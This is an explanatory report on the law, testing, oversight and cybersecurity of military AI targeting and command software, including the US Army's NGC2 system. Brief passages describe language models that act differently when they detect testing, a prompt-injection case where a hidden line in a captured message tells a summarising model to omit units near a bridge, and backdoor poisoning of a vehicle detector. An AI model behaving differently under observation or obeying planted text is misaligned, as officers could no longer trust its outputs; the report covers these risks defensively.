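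Congress may write the standard into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, which would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, manual control as a fallback, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act, which is already in force, concerns notification when the Pentagon waives parts of the directive. It also covers legal reviews, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

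### Britain, Australia and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it by supervising the weapon as it works or by setting its limits beforehand, so British policy does not require a person to approve every shot. Australia told the UN talks in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control", in which legal review, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and the approval of targets each add some control, and no single step has to provide all of it.

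Both approaches suit complicated systems better than a rule about one button, but they make it easier to lose track of who decided what. If the designer expects the operator to catch mistakes, and the operator assumes the testers have already found them, several layers of control may catch very few.

Both countries are also bound by treaty to review the legality of new weapons. Wood and Hamilton (2026) observe in *Winning by the Rules* that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can, so an approval can soon be out of date. A review of one version of a recognition network does not establish that the next version is lawful to use.

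International talks have produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and the UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the convention's review conference in November, lists 98 states in favour. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

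Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

### Software that only recommends

Most of these rules apply to weapons, but much of the software in a battle management system only advises. For example, a program may nominate a target to an officer, who then assigns it to a gun that has no autonomy and so meets every requirement of Directive 3000.09. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would classify AI that proposes courses of action.

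The directive's safeguards, such as realistic testing and approval by senior officials, apply only to systems labelled "weapon system". A target-nominating program without that label may get the same checks as office software. In the strike on the school in Minab, for example, a rule about the missile's autonomy would not have fixed the outdated records. The laws of war still required people to verify the target, but that duty falls on the commander and doesn't set a test that the software's developers must pass.

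CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run sequence from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring route planners and weather feeds under weapons rules and slow down harmless updates. An army can avoid most of that by requiring a weapon's level of testing and review only for programs whose output can lead to an attack without anyone going back to the original evidence. This rule would exempt a route planner for supply trucks but cover a list of protected hospitals, because a missing entry could lead to a strike on a hospital.

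The Senate committee's draft would partly achieve this by requiring records of how a system selected targets. Gallego also asked how the new directive would guard against the risks of AI-generated targeting recommendations. An army can apply its weapons rules to its own target-nominating software without waiting for the answer.

### How fast people should decide

The US Army commanders who promote NGC2 want to keep the human decision and speed up everything around it. Their case is strong where delays came from retyping coordinates or waiting for a radio channel, because nobody was exercising judgement then. According to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days during the war with Iran. If a headquarters cuts an hour's paperwork to one minute, it can give the officer making the decision ten minutes to think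 and still be far faster than before.

Headquarters tend to use the time that software saves to handle more targets, which leaves the officer no more time to think about each one than under the old system. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it.

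Armies can probably check targets carefully more often than talk of machine speed implies. At the rate of the war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, spending three minutes on each would take 17 hours of officers' time. Spending half an hour on each would take 170 hours, or about 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. Strikes come in bursts, so the busiest days would need more officers. A force that can carry out 340 strikes a day can find a few dozen people to check them, though they must have the right training and access.

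Other writers expect people to set only the purpose and the limits, while software chooses and carries out the steps. Scale AI calls its version "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and execute actions in several stages. Supporters can point out that commanders already work this way with people, since a division gives a brigade a task and lets it choose the method. But a brigade commander ordered to keep the far bank closed until noon will ask what to do about a bus full of refugees, while software may treat it as one more vehicle. The commander is also accountable for the result in a way that software cannot be.

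Setting limits in advance can be a real decision if the person knows what the limits will lead to. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that produced targeting recommendations in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think that this claim was likely wrong and that the program's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, choosing a confidence threshold was much of the decision about whom to attack. Whoever chooses a threshold should see how many wrong targets to expect from it and sign to accept that number.

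Another worry is that a division that can see every platoon on the map, and has software that drafts orders for all of them, will be tempted to command platoons directly. A lieutenant who receives a finished plan every hour gets little practice at making one, and may not know what to do when jamming cuts the link. The Senate committee was concerned enough to ask for a study of how AI use affects essential military skills. Defenders of the software reply that it could equally give the lieutenant a picture of the battlefield and planning tools that only a brigade used to have. Which of these happens depends largely on orders and habits. A division can let its subordinates choose how to carry out orders and reject the software's plan without asking, and it can hold regular exercises with the software switched off.

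Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It has also called for strict limits on the rest, including on the types of target and the area and duration of use. It holds that decision-support software should help people make the judgements the law requires of them, without replacing those judgements. Opponents say that existing law is enough and that an enemy may not accept the same limits. The second point is persuasive when delay endangers soldiers' lives, because a gun that is shelling a battalion may move within minutes and every extra check gives it time to fire again.

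That argument applies to some targets far more than to others, so a single standard of speed makes little sense. A commander could set different rules in the attack order:

| Target | What waiting costs | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile in flight | It may hit within a minute or so | Software may fire within limits that a commander has set |
| Enemy gun that is firing | More shells, and the gun may escape | One officer approves, after the staff have cleared boundaries and airspace in advance |
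| Vehicles on the move | The reported position becomes less accurate | One officer approves, using an image taken just before firing |
| Building | Usually very little | Two officers check separately, using a recent image and an up-to-date record of who uses it |

An officer could still treat a building as urgent by stating the reason and naming the person who agreed. The school in Minab was a fixed site, so it would still have been there after another half-hour spent checking its record.

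## Testing the system and arguing that it is fit to use

Rules about who approves an attack depend on figures such as how often the software is wrong and how many of its errors officers catch. A supplier's figures usually come from its own images and computers, so an army has to take measurements for its own use of the software and then decide whether the results are good enough.

### Why an acceptance test falls short

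When an army buys ordinary software, testers run an acceptance test, comparing its outputs with those expected under each requirement and accepting the product if they match. This suits a written rule, such as the one that holds any request for fire within 500 metres of a hospital. If the rule works at 499 metres, testers can expect it to work at 350, because the same line of code handles both.

A recognition network gives no such assurance. It may find a tank in one image and miss it in the next, where a shadow has moved. Testers cannot try every image or even every kind of scene. If they describe a scene by only ten conditions, such as season, light and camouflage, with four values for each, there are $4^{10}$ combinations, more than a million. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of values at least once with a few dozen well-chosen scenes, but those scenes can still miss a failure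 that occurs only when snow, low sun and a camouflage net are combined.

Test data has the fewest examples of the conditions that matter most in war. An army can film its own tanks on a range all year, but it will have few pictures of the enemy's newest tank, and even fewer of that tank in fog beside a burning lorry.

Language models add another difficulty because they may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a model leaves an important report out of its summary in one run out of 20. A single test run has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers should repeat each case and record the share of bad answers. Some language models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of how they will behave in the field.

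Finally, programs that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Suppose a detector correctly reports a tank of unknown allegiance. A second program translates the report for an older map that has symbols only for "friendly" and "hostile". As specified, it labels everything that is not friendly as "hostile". Both programs pass their own tests, but the map shows the tank as hostile when it may belong to an ally.

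### Stating the use and testing the model

A test programme starts with a written statement of what the system is for and the conditions it is meant to work in. For the detector that watches the river, that might be suggesting armoured vehicles to an officer, using one model of drone camera, from 500 to 1,500 metres up, in daylight and without snow. The statement should also cover what happens outside those conditions, because a detector will keep marking supposed vehicles in a blizzard unless someone makes it stop. It should include the pass marks too, since a team that sees the results first will be tempted to set the marks just below them.

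Testers then try the model by itself on held-out data, which are images the developers did not train it on. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers fit the model to a training set and choose its settings with a validation set. They share a test set with the testers so that both measure the same thing. The testers keep a separate, independent test set secret, and it must include conditions that the training data lacked. The secrecy matters because developers who can see a test set tend to adjust the model until it does well on that set, even if they don't mean to.

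The manual forbids the independent set from sharing any item with the other three, but this rule is too weak for drone video. Two frames a twenty-fifth of a second apart count as different items, but they show the same tank in the same light, so a network that has memorised one will recognise the other. Testers should ensure that the independent set shares no flight, place or date with the other sets.

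They should also report the results by condition, as in this invented example:

| Condition | Vehicles in the test | Vehicles found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, no snow | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Under trees or nets, no snow | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Snow | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 895 | 90% |

A buyer who reads only the last row will expect the detector to find nine vehicles in ten. In a winter campaign with 70% of vehicles in snow, 20% under trees or nets and 10% in the open, it would find about 69%. The figure for snow is also uncertain, because a result of 60 out of 100 is compatible with a true recall between 50% and 70%. Testers should therefore collect extra images of the rare conditions that matter, even though this makes the test set less typical of an average day.

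### Testing inside the whole system

The network on a vehicle's computer is often a compressed copy of the one that passed the first test, with its weights rounded to save memory. The Department of Defense manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of this compression. The copy also depends on everything around it. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles, the software puts 95% of those in the right place, the data layer matches 95% of them correctly with other reports, and 90% of the results reach the right officer in time. If these steps fail independently, the officer learns in time about

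$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 73\%$$

of the vehicles. Raising the detector's recall to 95% would lift this to 77%. Raising on-time delivery to 99% would lift it to 80%, so here the army would gain more from better radios than from a better model. A test of the detector alone could never reveal this. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, likewise warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correspond directly to its operational performance.

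Testers should also introduce faults deliberately. They can stop the aircraft feed, set one computer's clock five minutes slow, or load 1,000 duplicate reports, and see whether the checks on a fire request return "unknown" or "pass". For events too rare or dangerous to stage, they can feed simulated data to the real equipment, though somebody then has to check the simulation against real events.

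### Soldiers under stress

Once the equipment works, soldiers have to use it when they are tired and the communications links are bad. The most useful test design gives comparable crews the same problem with and without the software. Crews should be tested this way on the third night of an exercise as well as on the first morning.

The Department of Defense manual calls for testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the software does, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers can measure this by freezing the drone feed without telling anyone and timing how long the crew takes to notice. They can also vary the radio links on a schedule the crew doesn't know, from full capacity to a tenth of it, then a ten-minute break, and finally no connection.

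Joint Battle Command–Platform, an older Army program that provides tracking and messaging software for vehicles, shows what such tests can find. According to DOT&E, the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, Army evaluators tried one build in late 2012 and judged it a failure on every count. The software was unreliable and vulnerable to cyber attack, and too many messages failed to get through. A recognition network can't help a division if its messages don't arrive. The following May, a brigade tested the next build, which DOT&E found effective for messages and chat from tactical operations centres.

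Exercises often mix testing with experimentation. DOT&E noted in its account of the Army's 2014 network trials that the two need different scenarios, controls and data collection. During an experiment, engineers may improve the software by changing it every night in response to soldiers' feedback, but a test needs the same version throughout. A team that runs 100 trials on each of three versions cannot report them as one test of 300 trials.

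### An opponent who chooses the cases

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported in 2019 that an infantry battalion with electronic warfare and cyber equipment played the enemy when the Army tested its Command Post Computing Environment, the map and planning software for headquarters. Machine learning gives an opponent more to attack, so the enemy force in a test also needs decoys, camouflage nets, paint and false reports to mislead the software, and engineers who can tamper with the training data. It should be free to observe which attacks work and try again.

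Testers have to interpret the results of these attacks differently from an ordinary error rate, which applies only when nobody is choosing the cases to make the software fail. A detector may miss only 10% of tanks in a random sample. But if the enemy finds a net that reliably hides a tank from it, they will soon put one on every tank, and the detector will miss nearly all of them. It is more useful to report how long the opposing team needed to find the trick, what it knew about the software, and whether the crew noticed anything wrong. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, that is only weak evidence that an enemy with two years would also find nothing.

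### Recording the outputs without acting on them

In the last stage, the software runs on live data at a working headquarters, and testers record its outputs without showing them to the staff. This silent trial tests the software against real weather, data gaps and enemy activity without letting its errors hurt anyone.

Scoring a silent trial is the difficult part, because nobody has a list of the right answers. If the software nominated a vehicle that the staff ignored, either could be wrong. Testers have to settle each disagreement from later evidence, such as the next day's photographs. They also have to check a sample of the cases in which the software and staff agreed, in case both missed the same gun. Trials with soldiers are still needed because a silent trial cannot show how officers would react to the outputs.

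The army must also decide beforehand what a tester should do who sees an ambush that the staff have missed. The only decent choice is to warn the staff at once and record that the trial stopped being silent at that point.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a detector meets 300 civilian vehicles in its trials and nominates none of them. This does not show that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

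$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. Any higher error rate would probably have produced at least one error, so testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $3/n$:

| Independent trials without an error | Error rate that testers can claim to be below |
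|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If one error occurs in the 300 trials, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers would then need roughly 475 trials in total, with no further errors, to claim a 1% limit.

A short test that allows no errors also rejects a lot of software that deserves to pass. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. A test of 1,000 trials that allows up to four errors costs more but supports the same claim, and this detector would pass it 44% of the time.

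All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, and trials within one exercise seldom are. Perhaps the 300 encounters involved only 30 vehicles, each of which drove past the drone ten times. If the detector handled a blue lorry correctly at nine o'clock, it will probably do so again at ten. Survey statisticians correct for this with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials with each vehicle and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth

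$$\frac{300}{1+9\times 0.5} \approx 55$$

independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If $\rho$ is 1, they are worth only 30, and the limit is 10%. A clean record cannot reveal which value is right, since every result in it is the same. Testers have to estimate $\rho$ from earlier trials that included some errors.

An exercise counts as only one trial of any condition that stays the same throughout it. Ten days of testing in the Mojave Desert in July can produce thousands of detections, but none of them can be used to measure how the system performs in snow.

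Very low error rates are hard to prove by testing. At 200 fire requests a day, a division would need 150 days of silent trial to collect 30,000 cases, all from one front in one or two seasons. If an army needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000, it will usually have to restrict the software with fixed rules that people can read and check, or use it for a less dangerous task.

### An assurance case for a detector

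An assurance case connects the test results to a decision. It starts with a claim precise enough to be wrong: "In daylight and without snow, version 4 of the detector is fit to nominate armoured vehicles along this river to an officer who checks the original video before any attack." Below it stand smaller claims that together ought to make the main one true. Each needs evidence, and each needs a stated doubt that would defeat it. The figures in this example are invented:

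| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of its nominations are right | 150 of 240 were right in a silent trial | The division moves to an area where enemy vehicles are rarer |
| It rarely nominates civilian vehicles | No nominations in 600 separate encounters | Refugees arrive with farm machines that the test did not include |
| Officers catch most wrong nominations | They caught 80 of 100 planted errors, with three minutes for each case | Each officer receives more than 20 nominations an hour |
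| It stops outside its limits | It switched itself off in all 60 trials with snow or darkness | The program that checks for snow fails |
| The version in use is the version tested | Every detection carries a version number | A battalion retrains the model on local images |

The first sub-claim is well supported. The result, 150 out of 240, is about 63%, and the margin of error gives a range of 56% to 69%, all above half.

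The second looks better than it is, because by the rule above, 600 clean encounters support only an error rate below 0.5%. If 2,000 civilian vehicles pass along the river in a week, up to ten could be wrongly nominated. If officers catch 80% of those, two get through. The true number may well be zero, but this evidence can't rule out two mistaken attacks on civilians every week, and no single row of the table shows that risk. More than two could get through, because a vehicle that the detector mistakes for a tank may also look like one to a tired officer.

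A commander should refuse to sign this case. Testing alone would be slow, since lowering the limit to one mistake in ten weeks would take 12,000 encounters without one. A fixed rule could block all nominations on the road that civilians use, but the system would then miss any tanks there. Or the army could claim less for the detector and use it only to choose where a drone looks next.

Someone outside the development team should write the column of doubts, because developers find it hard to imagine how their own work will fail. Wherever possible, each doubt should also have a warning indicator, such as a weekly count of nominations per officer. A reviewer should also look for problems that the main claim leaves out, such as an outdated building record like the one in Minab.

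### What Washington, London and Canberra require

The Pentagon's manual is the most detailed official document on how to test. It tells programme managers to get access to the supplier's training data and models, record each model's abilities and limits, and plan how they will watch for changes after the software enters service. It also calls for a way to return to an earlier version if problems appear. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing done while engineers are still building a system.

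However, the manual concentrates on models trained from labelled examples and expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It therefore covers a tank detector but not a language model that summarises reports or drafts courses of action. This is a large gap, because much of the new software in a headquarters is of the second kind. Congress may help to close it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1533 of the act requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards and testing procedures. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the deadline as June 2027.

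The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Its cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. A team that cannot comply has to understand the risk and plan how it will reach compliance. The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does.

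JSP 936 comes closer than the American manual to requiring an assurance case. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, teams must keep a system within its stated operating limits, monitor it continuously, and include the risks of AI in the wider safety case. Suppliers must provide assurance about their products, including where the data came from. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the duties to monitor a model and to reassure the buyer after each change have not yet become concrete contract terms. Without such terms, suppliers may see no reason to give testers what they need.

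Australia concentrates on who is responsible for each system. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official to answer for the system at every stage of its life. This official must record and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next official before handing over. The policy also requires "robust Test and Evaluation" and reliable performance in well-defined uses, but it sets no test method, sample size or pass mark.

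The handover rule is worth copying. With such a rule, Patriot crews might have learned before 2003 what the US Army's own tests had found about misclassified aircraft.

### The Pentagon's test office after the cuts

In the United States, each service tests its own equipment, and DOT&E checks whether the tests were adequate. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed or had barely been tested. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to drop every function the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the civilian staff shrank from 126 posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The secretary expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster.

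GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the posts down by area:

| Date | All areas | Land and expeditionary warfare |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 89 | 19 |
| June 2025 | 30 | 4 |
| January 2026 | 45 | 5 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89 rather than 126, probably because they leave out some support posts. With either total, the office has regained only some of the posts it lost, and land warfare has regained one post out of 15. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in the same period. The office had two or three programmes per post before the cut, depending on which total is right, and nearly four in January 2026.

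Some programmes left the list for harmless reasons, such as cancellation or a merger. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They think weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

New software is especially likely to go without the office's oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier", a fast route for buying prototypes. The Army uses this route for some of NGC2's equipment. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees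 the responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled that month.

The public can also see less of the test results. By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to the defence secretary published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the lawmakers' demand for an explanation. The public knows about the failed messages of 2012 and the cyber-equipped battalion of 2019 because of such reports.

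An army programme office can no longer count on DOT&E to find what its own testers miss. It would be wise to pay for independent testers itself and bring them in early. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require testers to help shape the plan for buying a system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but eight months later it had acted on none of them, according to the Warren letter.

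### What the Army's evaluators reported about NGC2

The Army Test and Evaluation Command has written detailed reports on several NGC2 trials. GAO summarises one, on an Ivy Sting event in January and February 2026. The evaluators saw progress in all four layers of the system. The AI applications had advanced, the system exchanged data with the other services and with allies, and the computers could handle the software's demands. The radio links also worked, though the event did not test them to their limits.

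That last reservation goes back to at least 2015, when DOT&E wanted the Army's network trials to include harder battles against regular forces, because those would strain the network more and testers would learn more about it.

The evaluators still had to examine, in later events, how the data layer performs over jammed links, how smoothly data passes between formats, where the system is vulnerable, and how well it would survive new threats. GAO's summary gives no error rates for the AI applications, so "advancements" could mean that a detector finds more tanks, or only that more applications ran without crashing.

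The later trials in May and July were harder, but the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale while its own plan called for further testing until November. The next corps or division to receive the system should ask for the evaluators' results under jamming, each detector's recall and false alarms by season and terrain, and the version numbers those figures apply to.

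## Security, updates and dependence on suppliers

Test results describe one version of the software, used by authorised people on data that has not been tampered with. A stolen login, a careless contractor or a software update can invalidate those results.

### How an enemy or an accident can corrupt the system

Stolen access is the simplest attack. An enemy patrol that captures an unlocked tablet can read the map until someone notices the loss. Limiting a platoon leader's login to what a platoon leader needs reduces the damage, and logs show afterwards which records the thief opened and which messages the thief sent. Security also has to be easy enough for tired soldiers to use. Requiring only one login helps, but it leaves the tablet open to a captor, so headquarters needs a way to lock it remotely. The tablet could also lock itself after an hour without contact, but then jamming would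 lock out its rightful owner.

An application from an outside company may contain a flaw that lets an intruder run commands on the host computer. Scanning programs search the code for known kinds of flaw, such as a password written into the program. These programs miss many design mistakes and raise false alarms that somebody has to check. Isolation limits the harm from flaws the scan misses. Each application runs in its own compartment and can reach only the data it needs, so a flawed weather program cannot alter the target list.

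Tampering with training data is harder to notice. An attacker could add pictures of armoured vehicles with a white stripe on the roof, labelled "civilian lorry". The network may learn that a stripe means a lorry, and it will still pass its tests if no test image has a stripe. A contractor who accidentally mislabels a batch of images can do similar damage. The main defence is provenance, a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. Engineers can then remove everything from a suspect source and retrain the network. Spot checks are a weak substitute. If one image in 1,000 is bad, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 26% chance of finding a bad one.

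An enemy can also feed the software false reports without tampering with it, using decoys, fake satellite-navigation signals or a captured radio. The data layer should check that each message comes from a known device and that its content is physically possible. If a company appears to move 40 kilometres in a minute, its navigation is faulty or an enemy is interfering with its signals. A careful forger will avoid such jumps, so important reports still need a second source that the enemy would have to deceive separately.

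Language models add a security risk because they receive both their instructions and the documents they work on as text, and may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. A captured message could contain an instruction, invisible on screen, to omit the units near the bridge from any summary. Filters catch some of these instructions but cannot be relied on to catch them all. A model that reads outside text is safer if it has no permission to send messages or change records, and if the officer can open the original beside the summary.

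### The September 2025 memo

The early NGC2 prototype lacked several of these defences. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology chief responsible for authorising the prototype, set out the problems in an internal memo. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported three main findings:

- Access: any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or their job.
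- Logging: the system kept no record of what users did.
- Applications: the platform hosted outside companies' software that the Army had not assessed for security. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that somebody still had to assess.

Each problem made the others worse, so an intruder with one stolen login could have read everything and left no trail. Chiulli wrote that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access". The memo also criticised how the Army was managing the work. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes the memo's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

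Anduril, which led the team building the prototype, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Its partner Palantir, a data-analysis company, said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone the teams had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. In an earlier statement, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, Garciga described the memo as part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities".

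No one denies the findings in these replies. Palantir's reply is also narrow, since a platform with no known flaws can still host applications that are full of them. Prototypes normally have flaws, and security reviews are meant to find them early. But soldiers were already using this prototype to direct live howitzer fire that September, and restricting access is much easier before dozens of applications depend on that access.

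Garciga also expected to grant Palantir's cloud service a "continuous authority to operate". Under this arrangement, officials approve the supplier's process for building and checking updates, rather than a particular version of the system, as is usual. Each update can then go out without a new approval, so fixes reach soldiers sooner, but a weakness in the process can affect every update.

### Scanning and quarantine in 2026

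By the desert trial in July 2026, Army officials could give a better account of the system's security. They told Axios that every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the system, and that security teams kept scanning it in use. The Army had turned away suppliers that could not meet its requirements. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the platform's defences during the past year's trials and passed its findings to the developers.

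These measures directly address the memo's complaint about unassessed applications. Officials gave less detail about who can now open which data and what the logs record. The next headquarters should ask about both, and it can check the answers by logging in with a junior clerk's account and trying to open the target list.

During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators looked into whether an intruder had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. The episode shows that the quarantine works, but it could have been a false alarm. If each of 40 applications triggers a false alarm every 100 days, a division will needlessly lose an application every two or three days.

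An enemy might deliberately trigger a quarantine, because making the artillery software look suspicious would be almost as useful as breaking it. An army could therefore let the monitor cut off a weather program automatically, but require an officer's approval before it cuts off software that guns or air defences depend on. It could also keep a manual procedure ready in case the officer approves.

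### Fixed versions, retraining and learning in combat

Code needs security repairs throughout its life, and a learned model also needs updates because the enemy and the weather change. There are three broad ways to handle a model in service:

| Method | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed version | The test results still apply to it | The enemy learns what it misses |
| Retrain between missions | It can catch up within days | A hurried change breaks something that worked |
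| Let it learn during combat | It could adapt within minutes | Nobody has tested the version in use, and the enemy can influence what it learns |

Learning in combat would also leave every vehicle with its own version, since each would meet different examples.

West, Keene and colleagues argue for retraining between engagements in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* (*Australian Army Journal*, 2026), and consider adaptation during contact unrealistic with current technology. They want armies to be able to produce, check and deliver an update within 24 to 72 hours, using a deployable team of technicians. They also want armies to agree in advance which changes the team may make without asking.

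In one case that West and colleagues describe, from Ukraine in 2022, Russian camouflage and decoys had begun to defeat the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent fresh images to volunteer programmers, who retrained the model. The drones received the new version within days and could find Russian positions again. West and colleagues also see dangers in this, because nobody controlled the quality of the change and units that each deal with their own programmers can end up with incompatible software.

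In another case, US Marines got past a surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. West and colleagues predict that the trick would not have worked on later days if the army had retrained the model overnight. That is plausible, but a network retrained on a few dozen pictures of Marines in boxes may begin to report every box as a Marine.

The best precedent for the 72-hour update target is electronic warfare, in which an Australian unit already sends deployed aircraft new files describing enemy radars. Such a file is a list that an engineer can read, and adding one radar need not affect the other entries, whereas retraining a network can change its response to every image. The target is therefore reasonable only if the retrained network can be tested in that time, so an army has to collect the test images and set the pass marks before the war.

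Some changes need no retraining. If testers have already measured a detector at several confidence thresholds, a headquarters can switch between them in a minute and know roughly how the detector will perform.

### A controlled update, step by step

Suppose that the first snow falls on the division's river line.

1. **Trigger.** Officers reject twice as many of the detector's nominations as they did the week before, and scouts report vehicles that it missed. The army has agreed beforehand that either sign starts an investigation.
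2. **Retraining.** Engineers add 5,000 labelled images of vehicles in snow, after checking where they came from. They train on the old images as well, because a network trained only on new ones tends to lose what it learned before.
3. **Regression tests.** Testers repeat the earlier tests on the new version, along with new tests in snow, to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working.
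4. **Staged release.** One drone team first gives the new version a day's silent trial beside the old one. Then a company uses the new version, then a battalion. At each stage, a stated number of errors stops the release.
5. **Rollback.** Every computer keeps the old version, so that a unit can return to it at once.

The regression tests in this invented example use 1,000 vehicles in a mixture of weather, and count how many each version identifies correctly:

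| Vehicle type | Number in the test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 600 | 510 (85%) | 558 (93%) |
| Supply trucks | 300 | 240 (80%) | 270 (90%) |
| Rocket launchers | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 888 (89%) |

The average rises by almost five points, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the new version as more accurate. But it now misidentifies four launchers in ten instead of one in ten. The snow images included only a dozen launchers, which are built on truck bodies, so the network has learned to label most snow-covered truck shapes as supply trucks. If the enemy has 20 launchers across the river, the division will correctly identify about 12 instead of 18, and may leave the rest alone because it takes them for supply trucks.

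Testers should therefore set a limit for each important type as well as for the average. The best way to tell a real decline from chance is to compare the two versions image by image. Suppose the new version fails on 33 launchers that the old one got right, and gets three right that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 36 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split of 33 to 3 would practically never happen. A split of six to three would mean little, since nine coin tosses split at least that unevenly about half the time.

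The division could wait for more images of launchers. If it needs the better tank detection now and has the computing power, it could run both versions and have an analyst check any vehicle that the old version classifies as a launcher.

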